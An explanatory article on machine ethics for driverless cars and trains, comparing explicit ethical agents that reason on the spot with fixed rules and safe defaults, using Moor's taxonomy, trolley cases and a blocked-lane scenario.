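# Self-driving vehicles and trains as explicit ethical agents: moral reasoning on the spot versus fixed rules

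## What is an explicit ethical agent?

An explicit ethical agent is a machine that represents ethical considerations, such as the danger to a cyclist or the duty to obey traffic law, and uses them to decide the case before it. An implicit ethical agent doesn't consider right and wrong, but its design keeps it from doing wrong. Machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy, studies how machines should make ethical choices, including the choices of driverless cars and trains that can injure or kill people. Some people think these vehicles should be explicit ethical agents that reason about hard cases as they come up. Others would rather fix the rules before a vehicle enters service and add a safe default, usually to brake and stop, for anything the rules miss. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, raised the question about driverless trains, and it now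 applies equally to driverless taxis in city traffic.

### Moor's four kinds

The terms come from a classification that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006 and restated for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Ethical impact agents, the first kind, are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. The transport example is the robot camel jockey of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into their design. Aircraft, for example, carry devices that warn pilots when the ground is near or another plane is on a collision course. Moor described such responses as designed reflexes.

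Explicit ethical agents can process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor had no working example and thought a sophisticated one was still futuristic. A car would fit the description if it met a broken-down lorry and worked out whether the danger to oncoming traffic ruled out driving round it. Full ethical agents, such as ordinary human drivers, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor recommended building robots as explicit agents, which would act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", because he thought full agency too high a target and implicit agency too low.

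Dennis and Fisher (2024) build and check explicit ethical agents. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, they define such an agent as one that considers what is right and wrong as part of making its decision. Unlike a full moral agent, it cannot choose its own criteria of right and wrong, so its developer has to supply good ones.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, wrote that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents "may in some cases be only a matter of degree", and required only that an explicit agent have general principles or act as if it had them. Suppose engineers give a car one rule for one situation, then add exceptions that depend on more and more facts about the people nearby. At some point the list begins to work like a general principle of keeping people safe, without any single addition making the difference. Czyszczoń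 (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, places present autonomous vehicles towards the implicit end because their moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints.

### A definition from the outside

In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) objected to Moor on two counts. They wanted "ethical" to mean a concrete set of expectations that people have of a machine, because tying the word to ethical theories soon leads to questions about moral personhood. Their second objection was that Moor's test requires someone to inspect the machine's internal reasoning, which is often too complex and opaque for a regulator to understand.

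Their own definition starts from what an observer can establish. At a given choice, a machine is an explicit ethical agent if it meets two conditions:

- a theory of which actions are ethical partly predicts the machine's behaviour, and does so better than any other known theory;
- nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of the actions that this theory counts as ethical.

A learning system whose behaviour fits no ethical theory is therefore not an explicit ethical agent, because it lacks ethics. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues treat unpredictability as the evidence of autonomy, so a machine whose maker can guarantee its good behaviour lacks autonomy and does not qualify either. They give the example of a floor-cleaning robot in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If the maker can list every situation the robot could meet and prove that it never pushes the toddler down the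 stairs, the robot is an implicit agent. In an open environment, the maker cannot prove this. A robot that generally avoids pushing the toddler by weighing consequences may then be an explicit agent, even though it could one day choose wrongly.

The formal version uses four sets of options. A contains those open to the machine, Gα contains those the machine treats as permitted, and Gβ contains those the outside standard permits. C contains those the maker promised would never happen, so any of them would be evidence of a malfunction. C and Gβ never overlap.

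For an implicit agent, every option in Gα also lies in Gβ, all the options in Gα are ethically equal by the outside standard, and every other option is a malfunction (A \ Gα = C). An explicit agent must sort its options consistently with the outside standard. If it permits one option, it permits all those ethically equal to it, and it never treats a permitted option and a forbidden one as equivalent. It must also have at least one option that is wrong but not a malfunction, so (A \ Gβ) \ C is not empty.

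No machine can therefore be both an implicit and an explicit ethical agent at the same choice. An implicit agent already excludes from Gα every action the outside standard forbids, so any such action counts as a malfunction and the set (A \ Gβ) \ C is empty. Moor allowed for degrees, whereas Dyrkolbotn and colleagues draw a sharp line. The same machine may still fall on different sides of it at different choices.

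The clearest disagreement is over machines that use a table of utilities. An example is a car whose makers have given every outcome a number, heavily negative for an injured cyclist and slightly negative for a minute's delay, and whose program picks the action with the best expected total. By Moor's account, the car could reasonably be called explicit because it applies a general principle to whatever situation it meets. Moor suggested that a program with a large script for selecting and processing ethical information might be the best way to build such an agent. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call the car implicit. They point out that a calculator can be said to maximise the utility of correct arithmetic, but nobody thinks it engages in ethics. They would still call the car implicit if it inferred the numbers for itself, as long as the inference involved no autonomy. Yet they consider a person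 who tries to apply utilitarian principles an explicit utilitarian, even if that person gets every sum wrong.

Moor would judge a robot's competence mainly by the justifications it offers. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object that a machine could give persuasive reasons that had nothing to do with the cause of its behaviour, because several ethical theories can recommend the same action for different reasons.

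The same software can count as implicit or explicit depending on the definition. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues classify an unmanned vehicle with an ethical governor (a separate module that checks proposed actions against ethical principles and blocks or ranks them) as implicit. They say the same of a 2016 system for formally verified ethical choices, which Slavkovik developed with Dennis, Fisher and another colleague. That system is a program that ranks ethical principles and was written for an uncrewed aircraft. Dennis and Fisher discuss it under the heading of explicit ethics.

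The outside definition has the awkward consequence that a machine could stop being an explicit agent without any change to its code, simply because somebody proved a theorem about it. Applying the definition can also still require looking inside the machine. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues deny that a car programmed never to hit people, without exception, is reasoning ethically, but an observer would have to know the program to say so. Their test may suit a court that must decide who is liable for a crash. Moor's is more useful to an engineer deciding what to build, because it separates whether a car reasons about ethics from whether anyone can predict what it will do, and a car that reasons about ethics can still be entirely predictable.

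### Three meanings of "rule"

Arguments about rules and reasoning often run together traffic law, control constraints and moral principles.

Traffic law is public and written for drivers, and it is less rigid than it looks. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an automated vehicle that crosses a double yellow line to avoid hitting a bicycle, with no oncoming traffic, may violate the traffic code without breaking the law. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) asked what it would take to let automated vehicles break traffic rules to reduce risk, for example by speeding or mounting the pavement.

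A control constraint is a mathematical limit inside the software that plans the vehicle's path. Gerdes and Thornton (2016) explain in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* that the same mathematics can express the car's turning radius, a ban on crossing a lane boundary or a ban on hitting a pedestrian. The software rejects every path that breaks a hard constraint. A soft constraint normally holds too, but when no path satisfies all the constraints, the software replaces the ban with a high penalty and looks for the path with the lowest total penalty.

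A moral principle is a general claim about what matters, for instance that human life comes before convenience. The law may forbid crossing a solid line on the road, a constraint in the vehicle's planner may enforce that law, and the principle of protecting people from head-on collisions is a reason for having the line.

The dispute between fixed rules and moral reasoning on the spot is over how much to decide before deployment and how much to decide in each situation. A fixed rule requires or forbids an action in a given type of situation, and engineers do the moral weighing when they write it. With moral reasoning on the spot, engineers supply the principles and the machine works out which option satisfies them best. "Rules versus reasoning" describes this dispute badly, because an explicit agent may well use principles that its developers fixed and ranked years in advance.

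### The trolley cases

Much of the debate borrows its examples from moral philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks, with five men working on one and one man on the other. Anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot asked why we say the driver should steer towards the one man, when most of us would be appalled if a judge had an innocent man executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages. She answered that the driver must injure somebody and should do the least injury, whereas the judge would injure one person to aid others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to aid. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody, so Foot's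 answer seems to forbid throwing the switch, yet Thomson thought it permissible. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and everyone Thomson asked said this would be wrong. She explained that the bystander and the pusher both turn an existing threat from five people onto one, but pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights in itself, and turning a trolley onto another track does not.

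In these dilemmas, every available option harms someone or breaks a duty. An engineer could still program a driverless train with a fixed rule for Foot's case, to take the track with fewer people on it, and the train would remain an implicit agent. That rule depends only on the number of people, so it leaves out whatever reverses the verdict in the footbridge case, where the numbers are the same.

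### The blocked-lane case

How much a vehicle must handle on its own depends on its level of automation. SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over as long as it stays within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to work. Level 5 would have no such limits. Trains have a separate scale. A Level 4 car has no driver to settle hard cases, but it avoids some of them because its operational design domain excludes the roads where they arise.

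Most of the remaining cases are undramatic. For example, a Level 4 car on a two-lane road might come up behind a stopped delivery van blocking its lane. The car can pass only by crossing the solid centre line, which traffic law ordinarily forbids, and a cyclist is riding close to where the car would need to go. The car can wait behind the van, cross with a wide margin around the cyclist, or squeeze through at once. The merits of each option depend on how far the oncoming lane is clear, what the cyclist is about to do, and whether the van is likely to move.

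Gerdes and Thornton simulated a similar case, with an obstacle in the lane but no cyclist. When the lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed there, and the car and the obstacle together formed a larger obstacle for the traffic behind. When the boundaries were soft constraints, the car could go around the obstacle, either through the other lane in a passing zone with no oncoming traffic or along the shoulder if that was safe. Thornton's Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reports experiments with a real vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line.

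An implicit agent could handle the blocked lane with a hard constraint. Its engineers have forbidden crossing the solid line, so the planner discards every path across it and the car stops behind the van by default, regardless of the cyclist. A more permissive fixed rule might let the car cross if the van has stood still for a set time, the oncoming lane is clear for a set distance, and the cyclist is a set distance away. That car would get past more often but would still be an implicit agent, because its engineers weighed danger against delay when they chose the thresholds and the car only checks them.

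An explicit agent would represent the considerations themselves. These include the risk to the cyclist (the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity), the risk to anyone coming the other way, the duty to obey traffic law, and the delay to passengers and to the vehicles behind. It would assess each option against these considerations and rank the options by its principles. It might wait for the cyclist to clear the van and then cross, or stay put because of a blind bend. An ambulance in the queue behind could change its choice, even if no engineer had written a rule about ambulances and vans. Often both cars would wait, and a passer-by could not tell them apart.

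The soft-constraint car is harder to classify. It weighs crossing the line against other goals on the spot, but its programmers set the penalty for crossing, which is added to the same sum as the penalty for jerky steering. By the utility-table argument, it is an implicit ethical agent. This is a difficulty for Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, who also say that a vehicle could hardly be expected to break a traffic rule to prevent a serious accident without some explicit agency. A soft constraint allows a car to do exactly that. Moor's idea that the difference is one of degree fits this car better.

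Not everyone who works on automated vehicles regards the line as absolute. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts about the example of a car behind a cyclist and derived an order of priority from their answers: the safety of vulnerable road users comes first, regulation and the safety of the wider traffic system are important but conditional, and other values count only where safety does not suffer. An earlier version of the study, *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), records that several experts would have the car overtake even across a double yellow line, for reasons that included adequate distance from the cyclist and steady traffic flow. Those experts presented their reasons as equally important,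 so the ranking comes partly from the researchers. Either design could use it, since engineers could turn it into thresholds beforehand or have the car apply it when it reaches the van.

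## Why might a driverless vehicle need to reason about right and wrong?

The usual case for explicit ethical agents in transport goes back to the article by Allen and colleagues that raised the question about driverless trains. They argued that increasingly independent machines would need "ethical subroutines", meaning their own way to judge which options are acceptable. Other writers have since argued that good driving sometimes involves breaking a rule, that a machine should be able to justify its actions, and that people's ethical preferences vary too much to fix in advance.

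### The 2006 argument

In numbered steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Driverless systems make split-second decisions on which lives may depend.
2. Engineers often cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation.
3. Engineers therefore cannot settle all of these decisions in advance.
4. To minimise harm in a situation that nobody settled in advance, a system must recognise possible harm and choose its actions accordingly.
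5. Driverless systems therefore need some ability to assess whether their options are ethically acceptable.

Allen and colleagues supported step 2 by describing how companies build such machines. Hundreds of engineers work in different teams on different components, so perhaps nobody fully understands how the finished system will respond to a complex flow of new inputs. For step 4, they used the example of a toaster, which nobody blames for catching fire. A driverless system that unknowingly causes harm may be just as blameless, but that doesn't protect the person it injures.

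Step 2 can mean that engineers fail to foresee what the machine will do, or that they fail to foresee what will happen around it. Allen and colleagues wrote mostly about the machine. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), focused more on the surroundings. He wrote that designers of simple applications can anticipate every situation and program a response, but that a machine likely to meet circumstances they could not anticipate needs a way to evaluate its options explicitly.

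Wallach's version is stronger. If engineers cannot predict how their modules will interact, an ethics module is one more thing that can go wrong, and they might do better to build a simpler machine or test it for longer. Neither remedy will prevent situations that no engineer imagined, such as a cyclist falling off in an unexpected way beside a parked van.

### Bounded morality

Allen and colleagues also described how far engineers could get by treating ethics as extra constraints on a program. Some constraints would be specific, such as obeying posted speed limits, and others abstract, such as never harming a human being. They could be hard or soft, like philosophers' absolute duties and prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. With the right constraints and a formula for resolving conflicts, the machine would have what they called a "bounded morality". It would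 behave inoffensively as long as every situation it met fitted the general constraints its designers had predicted.

For example, the more permissive fixed rule for the blocked lane, with the wait set at one minute, could work for thousands of stopped vans. But if smoke starts pouring out of a van, waiting becomes the most dangerous thing the car can do. The engineers chose a one-minute wait because waiting seemed harmless.

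Abstract constraints cover more situations but are harder to apply. Any way past the van puts the cyclist at some risk, and all driving puts people at some risk, so a car designed to rule out every chance of harming a human being could not drive. Somebody has to decide how much risk to each person is acceptable.

An explicit ethical agent is also limited, because its developers choose which considerations it can represent. If they left out fire, it will weigh the cyclist and the traffic law without taking into account that the van is burning. Its advantage is that it can handle new combinations of the considerations it does represent. Allen and colleagues admitted that moral theories often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and that some principles may be impossible to compute because the consequences of any action are essentially limitless. They wrote that if clear limits to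 artificial moral agents emerged, people would need to intervene more in these machines' decisions.

### Is safety engineering enough?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue, roughly, that people can make dangerous machines safer without teaching them ethics. Manufacturers put guards over lawnmower blades and sensors in lift doors, and people can limit where they use a machine. For example, the designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this is not a moral problem because the program only plays Go.

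The lawnmower example is an objection to step 4, because a lawnmower's guard prevents harm without recognising it. The Go example is used to argue that complex machines are unpredictable but that nothing about ethics follows from this, since people can keep such a machine away from places where its unexpected behaviour would hurt someone. For a driverless car, the equivalent of the Go board is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself.

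Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, is used in life-and-death situations, but the human operator makes the decision.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) is a joint reply by machine ethicists and commentators. In it, Fabio Fossa argued that whether a machine has a moral role depends on its task, so automating a task that requires moral agency from a person gives the machine that role. Ben Byford added that people cannot react fast enough to make a considered decision in a moving car, so it may be safer never to return control to the occupant. Unlike Corti, a Level 4 car has no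 operator to make the hard decisions.

The comparison with a lift door is also weak because stopping a car can endanger people. A door that reopens when somebody is in the way delays the other passengers by a few seconds, but a car that stops whenever it is in doubt may block an ambulance or surprise the driver behind. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins challenge machine ethicists to say what "moral" adds to "safe", and part of the answer is that an action that is safe for one person may be dangerous for another.

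Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, even though they agree with much of the critique. They write that a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once on an open motorway, but not in an unavoidable collision or a risky manoeuvre that sets the passenger's safety against somebody else's. General design principles such as transparency and accountability do not determine how the car should divide safety between people in those cases.

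In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) offer a useful test of when safety engineering is no longer enough. Their first example is an automated factory that must shut down whenever a person walks onto the production floor. Detecting the person may be technically difficult, but the system then has no ethical question to resolve, so the factory is causally complex without being morally complex. Cave and colleagues count automated metro trains among the machines that already work acceptably under external constraints, although trains and cars differ in what they can choose.

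A setting is morally complex, on their account, if it meets two conditions:

- human ethicists cannot formulate a general and fully specific principle for what to do;
- the machine can face an open-ended range of morally distinct situations, so nobody can list them beforehand.

A driverless vehicle might need to reason about right and wrong because duties can compete, because it can be hard to tell which features of a situation matter morally, or because the vehicle is uncertain about the facts. A car that mistakes a plastic bag for a child and brakes hard endangers the people behind it, while the opposite mistake may kill a child. Choosing how readily the car should brake therefore means comparing the moral weight of the two errors. Engineers can make this comparison in advance if the possible situations are few enough to list.

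The 2006 argument therefore works only if driving is morally complex, and not just full of surprises that a car could handle by braking. Safety engineering works well when one option is clearly safest for everybody, but poorly when somebody has to bear a risk for somebody else's benefit.

### Breaking a rule to drive well

People expect automated vehicles to provide mobility, keep road users safe and obey the traffic code. According to D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, a vehicle can usually do all three, but in exceptional scenarios safety conflicts with the rules of the road. The argument for reasoning is that following a rule is sometimes worse than breaking it, and that whether this is so depends on facts available only at the time. Reed and colleagues add that a vehicle which breaks a rule to reduce risk should do so with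 appropriate transparency.

Suryana and colleagues showed their experts a case much less dramatic than a trolley case. A car is taking a commuter to an important meeting and will arrive on time in 20 minutes if it keeps its speed, but the cyclist ahead is travelling at half that speed. No safe passing zone is in sight, though the lane across the double yellow line is empty for the moment. They contrast this with the United Nations benchmarks for automated driving, which compare a vehicle with a competent and careful driver when, for example, another car cuts in. They call the benchmark cases ethically straightforward because everybody gains if the vehicle avoids the crash. In the cyclist's case, the passenger would gain from overtaking, while the cyclist would carry most of the risk.

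Some critics accept that driverless systems act in situations where lives are at stake, but deny that the moral part of such decisions belongs to the system. They point out that legislatures and courts, rather than individual drivers, decide whether speeding, tailgating or running a red light is wrong, and argue that a car has no more need than its owner to revisit those decisions. Where the law leaves room for judgement, engineers can program the car to be less flexible than a person, for instance by always waiting for a generous gap.

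The critics are right about most driving, since a car does not need a theory of ethics to stop at a red light. Their reply is weaker when the purpose of a law is itself a reason to break the letter of it, as it may be for the car behind the smoking van. Always waiting for a larger gap also causes delays. The commuter would only be late, which is acceptable for the sake of the cyclist's safety, but the car behind the commuter's might be carrying someone to hospital.

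A more technical reply is that exceptions can also be written as rules. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes Manas and Paschke's framework, which arranges traffic rules in layers. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception permits crossing it to pass a stalled vehicle if the car does so cautiously. The framework states both in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must hold over time, so a monitoring program can distinguish justified violations from unjustified ones. If the car makes an otherwise illegal manoeuvre to avoid an accident, it logs the exception that permitted the manoeuvre.

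A car can break a rule without moral reasoning if engineers have already written an exception for the situation, as they can for stalled vehicles. But an exception that tells the car to act "with caution" doesn't specify how much caution is enough. If engineers translate the phrase into distances and speeds, they have written another fixed rule, which will have exceptions of its own. If they let the car work out how much caution a cyclist needs, it still has to do the moral weighing when it applies the exception. The argument that cars need moral reasoning because they must sometimes break rules therefore depends on whether engineers can write exceptions faster than new ones become necessary.

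### Being able to give reasons

Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics* (2011), give a different reason for preferring explicit principles. They report Susan Leigh Anderson's view that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its behaviour. It must cite, in language people can understand, principles that they find intuitively acceptable and that it actually used to calculate what to do. A car that crossed the line beside the smoking van should be able to report that the danger from the fire outweighed the duty to stay in lane.

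Cave and colleagues treat morality as a social system as well as a standard for individual decisions. People ask one another for reasons, and demand an apology or compensation when the reasons are bad. Machines could take part in some of this if they could represent and communicate the moral reasons for their decisions, and if their explanations reflected how the decisions were made.

How much this matters depends on whether people can judge the machine by its results. Cave and colleagues compare a program that recommends patients for one cancer treatment with a program that manages every treatment decision in a hospital. Doctors can judge the first by rates of death and illness, so they may come to trust it without an explanation of its decisions. The second has to decide which groups of patients come first, and survival figures alone cannot show whether those decisions are fair. Driverless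 cars resemble both programs. Crash statistics can show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, but a low overall total could hide that the cars protect their passengers by giving cyclists less room.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that moral machines would earn trust in this way. They ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, its designer or the development process. A code of conduct for designers, and standards and certificates for the process, can support trust without requiring the car to reason about ethics. They also think it is inconsistent to justify moral machines by their unpredictability and then expect people to trust them.

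A rule-based car can also record which exception to its rules it applied, and its engineers can explain why they wrote that exception. Their explanation is often better than an explicit ethical agent's, because they can be held responsible for it. The need to justify decisions is a reason to keep a readable record of how the car made each choice, whether by applying a rule or by comparing principles. That need favours an explicit agent only when the fixed rule did not suit the situation, because then the engineers' reason for the rule does not justify what the car did.

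Cave and colleagues warn that if a system is good at giving convincing ethical explanations, someone could exploit it to make people accept seriously unethical behaviour. An investigator would therefore need to check a car's stated reasons against its sensor data and code.

### Preferences that change

In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that designers cannot fix ethical preferences once and for all, because these preferences differ between individuals and groups, change with context, and may conflict. They thus question the assumption behind every approach so far, that somebody can settle the right principles even if applying them is difficult.

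Autili and colleagues give the example of a drone that monitors the environment. It adapts its flight path and sensors in flight to balance data quality against battery life, disturbance to wildlife and nearby residents' privacy. The acceptable amount of disturbance may depend on the season, and people may expect more privacy near their homes than in a nature reserve. Autili and colleagues therefore propose that designers specify how the drone collects and updates preferences and detects conflicts between them, but leave "empty slots" for the preferences themselves. While in service, the drone would negotiate between the interests of its operators, local residents and others. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not offer a working system.

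It borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of the non-negotiable requirements of law, regulation and safety. Soft ethics covers the choices that remain within those limits. For the drone, aviation safety rules fall under hard ethics, and the trade-off between data quality and wildlife falls under soft ethics.

The distinction greatly limits what the argument can show about cars, because the most serious questions in driving concern safety and law. Hard ethics would cover the cyclist's safety and, in most cases, whether to cross the solid line. Soft ethics might cover how long the car holds up traffic before looking for a way round, or whether it takes a short cut through a residential street.

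Even where people's preferences vary, critics who want cars to follow the law argue that a car could follow its owner's preferences instead of reasoning about right and wrong. Owners could choose the settings, or software could infer their values from past behaviour and apply them to the car. These critics concede that most people leave settings at the default. A bigger problem is that the car's behaviour also affects other people, such as cyclists, who have no say in its settings.

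Cave and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that machines may impose too much uniformity. A human driver's way of settling a hard case affects few people, but a manufacturer's algorithm could settle it the same way everywhere. The algorithm might unintentionally spread its programmers' values, which Cave and colleagues call value imperialism.

The philosophical problem can be expressed mathematically. On one view, all possible actions have a total ordering, so that of any two actions, either one is better or they are equally good. On the other, values such as privacy and safety sometimes cannot be compared, so the ordering is only partial. For some pairs of actions, neither is better than the other, and they are not equally good either. No amount of reasoning can find the best action in such a case, because there isn't one, but the car still has to act.

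A fixed rule has the same problem, since it also applies one group's choice to a whole fleet. Preferences that varied from place to place would make the fleet less uniform but somewhat less predictable. A cyclist who had learned how much room these cars leave in one town would have to learn it again in the next.

### Can a machine be a moral agent at all?

The most general objection is that machines cannot reason about right and wrong. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021) divides the debate into a standard approach, about whether robots have the features of traditional moral agency, and a functionalist approach, about whether they can perform its functions.

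*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026) considers the standard approach from the perspective of virtue ethics, which concerns a person's character and motives as well as their actions. A car might behave just like a virtuous driver without being virtuous, because virtue also requires perceiving the situation and acting for the right reasons. An artificial agent has no such experience and can only infer patterns of behaviour.

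Evans and colleagues also object to what they call the standard view of machine ethics, which holds that morally acceptable behaviour in machines comes from simulating human moral reasoning or capacities such as emotion. They argue that computers manipulate symbols, while programmers and users supply the meaning. A picture labelled "cat" teaches a program nothing about what a real cat is. Concepts such as dignity are even harder for it to grasp, because people draw on history and a lifetime of education when they deliberate about them. Evans and colleagues conclude that machines cannot make ethical decisions, although their actions can have ethical effects.

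These objections deny that the assessment in step 5 would be real moral deliberation, but the 2006 argument does not depend on that. Allen and colleagues wanted machines to act "as if they were moral agents", and disagreed among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind. Wallach later wrote that even if robots cannot be true moral decision-makers, there is still a practical need for them to make some moral decisions. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* (2021) reports that Beavers distinguishes a responsible moral agent from a moral agent, which is anything that does the morally right thing, however it comes to do it.

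In their contribution to the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons write that machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible. They see this as a good thing because they think the people who designed and built a machine should be blamed for its unethical behaviour.

Evans and colleagues also give ethics a larger role than their title suggests. They imagine a coffee machine that decides whom to serve and ends up serving young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, yet people would rightly call the result discrimination, so its designers must limit what it can do. Evans and colleagues propose "tactical ethics" for cars. Human experts identify the morally important facts beforehand and write profiles for handling competing claims, and the car applies a profile to the people around it. One profile protects the passenger in an unavoidable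 collision unless this would kill another road user.

Experts do the moral thinking in this scheme, but the car still represents people's claims and compares them on the spot, so Moor could reasonably call it an explicit ethical agent. Evans and colleagues deny that the car understands what it is doing, but an engineer can agree with them and still build much the same machine.

Human disagreement about right and wrong is a more serious obstacle. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a machine could reason better about morality than a person only if there were a known standard to judge it by. Not everyone would agree that a car should drive off a cliff and kill its passenger to save five people in another car. Anderson and Anderson, who support machine ethics, partly agree. They think it unwise to build machines that act autonomously in areas where ethicists disagree, but they believe that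 ethicists agree about many particular dilemmas.

Cars that followed this advice would not reason through trolley cases, which are designed to be controversial. A driverless car cannot hand the decision to a person at the last moment, so it would have to fall back on a fixed rule or a safe default.

### What reasoning might cost

A person can accept the whole 2006 argument and still think ethical reasoning would do more harm than good in a vehicle. Cave and colleagues believe there are good initial reasons for machine ethics, but insist on weighing them against the risks.

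A machine that reasons perfectly will still go wrong if it starts from false information, for example if it fails to detect a person. A small systematic error in a large manufacturer's software can do serious harm in total because it affects many vehicles, whereas a driver's bad habit affects only one. Machines also fail in circumstances where people would not, which makes their mistakes harder to anticipate. Hackers or malicious designers could corrupt the ethical component, and Cave and colleagues cite an argument by Vanderelst and Winfield that such components may be especially vulnerable. Rule-based software can also have bugs and be hacked, so these risks count against ethical reasoning only to the extent that it increases them.

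Cave and colleagues also worry that automation can hide a lack of skill and erode the skills people have, then fail in the unusual situations where someone needs to step in. They mention Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded poorly to a stall. Moral judgement may fade in the same way if people stop practising it, and people may feel less responsible for decisions a machine has made. Another risk is that a machine capable of moral reasoning might come to have interests that people would be obliged to respect, though this seems remote for a car that compares the risks to a cyclist and a passenger.

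If developers cannot manage these risks, Cave and colleagues suggest that regulation could restrict automated moral reasoning to low-risk settings. Adam Poulsen makes a similar proposal in the joint reply. He favours explicit ethical agents where they are sensible, but would give them only "limited moral freedom" in predetermined situations and would never let them interfere with safety measures. He would not give a surgical robot ethical reasoning, because changing plans during an operation could injure the patient.

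Limits like these make the case for reasoning stronger when a car is waiting behind a van than in the split-second decisions about life and death with which the 2006 argument began. In those split-second decisions, errors do the most harm and people agree least about the right answer. The waiting car has time to compare its options and can safely stay where it is if the comparison is unclear.

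## Can rules written in advance cover every situation?

A single rule can cover many situations, so engineers don't need to write a separate rule for each one. This weakens the argument that vehicles need moral reasoning because the road produces more situations than engineers could write rules for. The best-documented failures of driverless cars have also mostly involved situations that their makers already knew about.

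### Counting situations

Suppose a car describes every scene with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the centre line is solid, whether a cyclist is near and whether an ambulance is approaching. The features can combine in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways. An engineer who wrote one instruction a minute, day and night, would need two years to cover them all. With 30 features, the job would take about 2,000 years.

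A rule set for 20 yes-or-no features does not need one entry per combination, because each rule can ignore most of the features. "Brake if a person is in the path" depends on only one feature, so it covers half the combinations. A rule with three conditions covers an eighth of them, and a rule with k conditions covers 2²⁰⁻ᵏ combinations. Twenty rules, each triggered by the presence of a different feature, would cover every combination except the one in which all the features are absent, and a default would cover that one.

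These rules can conflict because they overlap. Only 20 combinations trigger exactly one of the twenty rules, while another 1,048,555 trigger at least two, which may give opposite instructions. Engineers can settle such conflicts by ranking the rules, but a single ranking works well only if the same rule should take priority every time. Staying behind a stopped van is normally better than crossing the solid line, but smoke from the van can make crossing the better choice. Each exception like this needs an extra rule with more conditions, which covers fewer combinations. If every feature could change which action is right, engineers would again need nearly one entry per combination.

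Most driving situations are not nearly that bad. A car about to hit a child should brake regardless of the road markings. Features that nobody listed are a more serious gap, because no rule can help with something the car has no way to represent.

### Some answer or an acceptable one

A rule set is complete if it selects an action for every possible description the car could give of its situation. It is adequate if the action it selects from the car's description is acceptable in the real situation, for every situation in the operational design domain.

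A rule set can easily be made to cover every situation by adding an instruction to brake and stop whenever no other rule applies. Engineers can confirm this coverage by checking the program, but that check can't show whether the vehicle's actions are acceptable, which depends on the world outside the program and on what people think is right.

The industry calls the safe stop after a fault or a crash the "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the option with the least risk. How safe it is to stop depends on where the car is, and cars do not always stop when they should. In May 2026 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled its cars over flooded roads. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*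 (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, a car on a faster road might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. Another vehicle may hit a car that stops in a fast lane, but driving on into deep water is also dangerous.

A car with a complete set of rules can still do something unacceptable for several reasons:

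- a missing rule: no rule mentions the feature that matters, so a general rule or the default decides;
- a conflict: two rules apply and the wrong one wins;
- misperception: the car applies the right rule to the wrong scene, so that even a perfect rule fails;
- poor judgement: the rule leaves something for the car to estimate, and it estimates badly.

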